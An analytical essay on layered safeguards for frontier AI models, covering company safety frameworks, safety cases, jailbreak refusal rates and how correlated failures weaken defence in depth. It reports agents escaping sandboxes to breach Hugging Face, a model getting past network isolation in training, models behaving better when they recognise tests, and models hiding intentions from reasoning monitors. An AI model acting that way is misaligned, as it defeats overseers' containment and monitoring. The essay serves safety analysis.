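| Proof that layers fail independently | Not required | Not required, though the developer must build several layers | Not required |
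| After a bypass | Review whether the safeguards are still sufficient | Find and fix it before it meaningfully helps an attacker cause a catastrophe | Update the safety case |

Anthropic's standard is the most specific of the three about the attacker, so it is the easiest to test. It also requires the developer to show, before release, how quickly it can fix a bypass. That is sensible because the harm from a bypass depends on how long it stays open. But an analyst would have to credit the repair team as a separate control, with evidence of how soon it notices a bypass.

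None of the three companies addresses whether its safeguards fail independently, which is the condition that matters most for multiplying their failure probabilities. But they don't claim to multiply them. They ask people to judge the safeguards as a whole, and those people may well consider overlap without a rule that requires it, though an outsider can't tell whether they did.

### The decision to release Astra

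OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no safeguard standard for models at the Critical level. It tells OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified one. OpenAI first needed that standard in 2026, for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, described the protection this required, and concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But it published the requirements and its conclusion together, so readers can't tell whether it set the standard before it saw the results.

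The safeguards against malicious users include the model's refusals of harmful requests, classifiers that screen what passes through the system, and staff who look for abuse afterwards and act against it. OpenAI reports a refusal rate for the first layer. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The miss rates are therefore 8.5% and 41%, equivalent to risk reduction factors of about 12 and 2.4.

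A factor of 12 would just qualify as a protection layer in a chemical plant. But it applies to a fixed set of jailbreaks, and a real attacker can keep trying. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 tries would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. The post gives no rate for the classifiers on the requests that Astra failed to refuse, which an analyst would need to estimate the two layers' combined effect.

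To check for harmful actions that the model takes on its own, OpenAI built tests with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued these targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had set the other safeguards to only observe, which is the right way to test one layer because the results then reflect the model's behaviour alone. The post doesn't state how many tests there were, so an analyst can't tell how low a failure rate Astra's result supports.

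OpenAI hopes that future models will behave so well that the systems monitoring them never have to act. If that happens, the monitoring will have no record of catching real misbehavior, and OpenAI will have to rely entirely on planted test cases to show that it works.

### What a safety case contains

Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case, and OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers have long written them for other dangerous systems.

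For the running example, the claim might be that no more than one attempt a year succeeds, and the evidence would be test results for A, B and C. The argument would have to explain how three separate results support a claim about the whole system. To do that, the writer must either show that the layers fail independently or allow for the overlap in their failures. If the writer only listed the test results, readers could easily miss that this step was missing.

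*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make that a system is safe into four types: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Only the second type is about layers of security in the usual sense.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) works through the case of a hypothetical developer. The developer first pays testers to get dangerous help from the model with its safeguards running, and records how much effort this takes. It then enters that effort into a model of would-be attackers, which estimates how many would give up and how much harm the rest would do. If the expected harm is low enough, the developer concludes that the safeguards are adequate. After release,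 it keeps updating the estimate as new ways past the safeguards are found.

A made-up calculation shows how effort becomes risk. Suppose that 100 people a year want dangerous help from a model, and that the number willing to spend at least t hours on getting it is

100 × e^(−t/20)

Suppose also that safeguards A and B each take 30 hours to beat.

| What an attacker has to do | Hours | People who persist |
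|---|---|---|
| Beat A and B separately | 60 | 5 |
| Find one method that beats both | 30 | 22 |
| Copy a published method | 2 | 90 |

The first two rows differ because of dependence between the layers. A developer who tested A and B separately and added the hours would expect 5 people to persist, when the true number might be 22. The published example avoids this mistake because its testers attack the safeguards together. If they find a method that beats both, the measured effort will be lower.

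Dependence can still enter later in the argument, because one attacker can publish a method and save the others the work. The third row shows the effect of such a publication, which is why the updating step matters so much. But that step is weaker if a developer uses the same classifier to block requests and to look for abuse afterwards. A request that fools the classifier is then missed both times, and the estimate of risk stays too low.

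People who persist may also be better than average at everything else an attack requires. Suppose 10 of the 100 could complete the rest of the project. If persistence and skill are unrelated, the 5 who get past both layers can be expected to produce one success every two years. If all 5 are among the skilled 10, there will be 5 successes a year, ten times as many. Testers can't detect a link between persistence and skill by attacking the model, because it depends on who the attackers are.

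### Safeguards during training

In the summer and autumn of 2026, safeguards failed while OpenAI was still testing its models or using them internally. In July, agents in a cyber evaluation escaped their sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how evaluations before internal use missed new kinds of failure in a long-running model. The company then paused access and added evaluations and monitoring. In September, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training got past the network isolation meant to keep it off the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

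On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports. It does not cover models that a company has already deployed, internally or externally.

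Alignment training aims to make harmful attempts rarer. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), that would lower the frequency of the initiating event, so an analyst should not count the same improvement again as a layer. Developers can measure this frequency with tests like those OpenAI used on Astra, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI therefore proposes that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which a run can't go ahead.

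Containment is the best candidate for separate credit because it does not depend on the model's goals. Testers can also measure how well it holds by attacking it. OpenAI proposes using versions of the model in training as the attackers. The resulting credit would apply only to models about as capable as those attackers, so each more capable model would need a new test.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two changes that would help justify giving containment credit. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet, which resembles the LOPA rule that no single failure may disable two layers. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable from a research cluster, which is like removing the login service that detectors A and B share.

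Developers can justify credit for monitoring by testing it on planted cases, but its effectiveness also depends on the other two safeguards. OpenAI's monitors read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, so they work less well on a model that doesn't write down what it intends. A model may learn to leave out bad intentions if an automated grader penalises them in its reasoning during training, so OpenAI proposes hiding the reasoning from graders. A mistake in alignment training could therefore both make a model behave badly and weaken the monitor meant to catch it.

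Suppose a model would make 100 harmful attempts a year during training, and alignment training prevents 90 of them. If containment and monitoring each miss 10% independently, 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 attempts succeed a year. But the 10 remaining attempts may be the ones the model has learned to hide. If monitoring misses half of those, 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 succeed. Testing the monitor on attempts from a model without alignment training would not reveal this higher miss rate.

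OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If models from one family are used to attack the sandbox in testing, to monitor the agents inside it and as the agents themselves, a blind spot in that family could affect every stage. The measured overlap between AI judges is a good reason to test for shared blind spots.

The proposal also adds a human layer, in which several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the run (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). This is the right arrangement for catching errors, because only one manager has to notice a problem. But the managers would all read the same document, so they could miss the same errors. If each alone would miss 10% of bad cases, three independent reviewers would together miss 0.1%. Under the nuclear industry's formula for high dependence, they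 would miss about 3% (0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55).

### How much credit the monitoring has earned

The September failure is the clearest example of one layer catching what another missed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at it three minutes later. This is a real success, but by the rule for clean runs, one catch in one trial rules out only a miss rate above 95%.

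OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The company also believes that the safeguards it already used on released models would have prevented the incident. Both claims concern an attack the developers had studied, so they deserve about as much weight as a test that retries a known bypass after a repair.

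The replay is more useful as evidence about timing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If the response teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. That leaves plenty of time to stop a harmful sequence that takes 30 hours, so the monitoring could be given credit for preventing it. If the harm takes ten minutes, the monitoring can be given credit only for limiting what follows.

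The other weakness was that, before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run that used tools. It has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

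In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the Hugging Face incident had shown why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient, and relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. It thus adjusts the credit it gives each layer qualitatively as the evidence changes.

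### What public bodies ask for

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in 2025. It asks developers to work through five steps:

- state what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom
- describe the safeguards they plan to use
- collect evidence that these are sufficient
- plan how to keep assessing them after release
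- justify why the evidence and the plan are enough

Stating the requirement first prevents a developer from adjusting it to fit the results. The last step is a small safety case. The institute lets each developer choose the required level of protection, so two companies could follow all five steps and accept very different risks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign must use safety mitigations that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. They must also state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, normally with measurable tiers based on what the model can do. They may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

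Two of the code's requirements affect how much credit a mitigation can be given. A developer whose decision relies on a mitigation must assess how well it works and whether someone could bypass, disable or subvert it. The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about the mitigations. An analyst could use that margin to allow for layers failing together, as a nuclear engineer uses a beta factor. But the code does not specify the size of the margin, set a maximum failure rate, or require developers to show that their layers fail independently.

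A developer must update the model report it sends to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think that something has seriously undermined its case for accepting a risk. A general bypass of a safeguard the case relied on would surely qualify. This is a stronger duty than an internal review, because the regulator sees the revised argument.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with the AI Act and California's law on frontier models. Its risk assessments cover models OpenAI has released. They also cover some internal use, where the risk is that a model gets round oversight.

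### Numbers or judgement

The argument for numerical standards is that qualitative ones hide the steps where mistakes occur. A group of experts who find three safeguards "sufficient" may have assumed a joint miss rate of one in 1,000 or one in 20, and perhaps none of them could say which. If they had to write the figure down, others could ask how they got it, and they would have to revise it after a bypass. A numerical limit would also let outsiders show that a developer had failed to meet its own standard.

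However, the most important figures hardly exist. Nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a new model, and the safeguards change with every release, so the Frontier Model Forum's doubts about risk thresholds are reasonable. A required failure rate could also do harm if developers met it by testing on easy cases or by multiplying the failure rates of safeguards that fail together. Analysts in the process industry still misuse the method, even with decades of failure records.

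Assurance researchers, who study how to justify confidence in critical systems, want more rigour but don't reduce it to a number. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national AI safety frameworks and found that none mentioned guards, diversity or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a "fox guarding the henhouse". They want developers to put a well-understood guard outside the model and write an assurance case that states how much confidence each claim deserves.

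OpenAI and Anthropic have since written defence in depth into their policies, so that part of the criticism is out of date. The point about guards still applies, because many of the new layers are AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. A classifier that screens requests is outside the model it protects, but it is hard to call the classifier strongly assured when a different type of attack can make it miss far more, as happened to the guard model around Vicuna. Restricted permissions and network isolation are closer to what Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind, although one of these controls failed in September and an AI monitor caught the result.

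The two positions are closer than they look, since developers can already measure some of what a safety case needs. They could report how often the complete set of safeguards fails against testers with a stated amount of time and access, and how often each layer catches attacks that got past the previous one. Neither figure requires guessing how many attackers there are. People would still have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they would know how much protection they were assuming.
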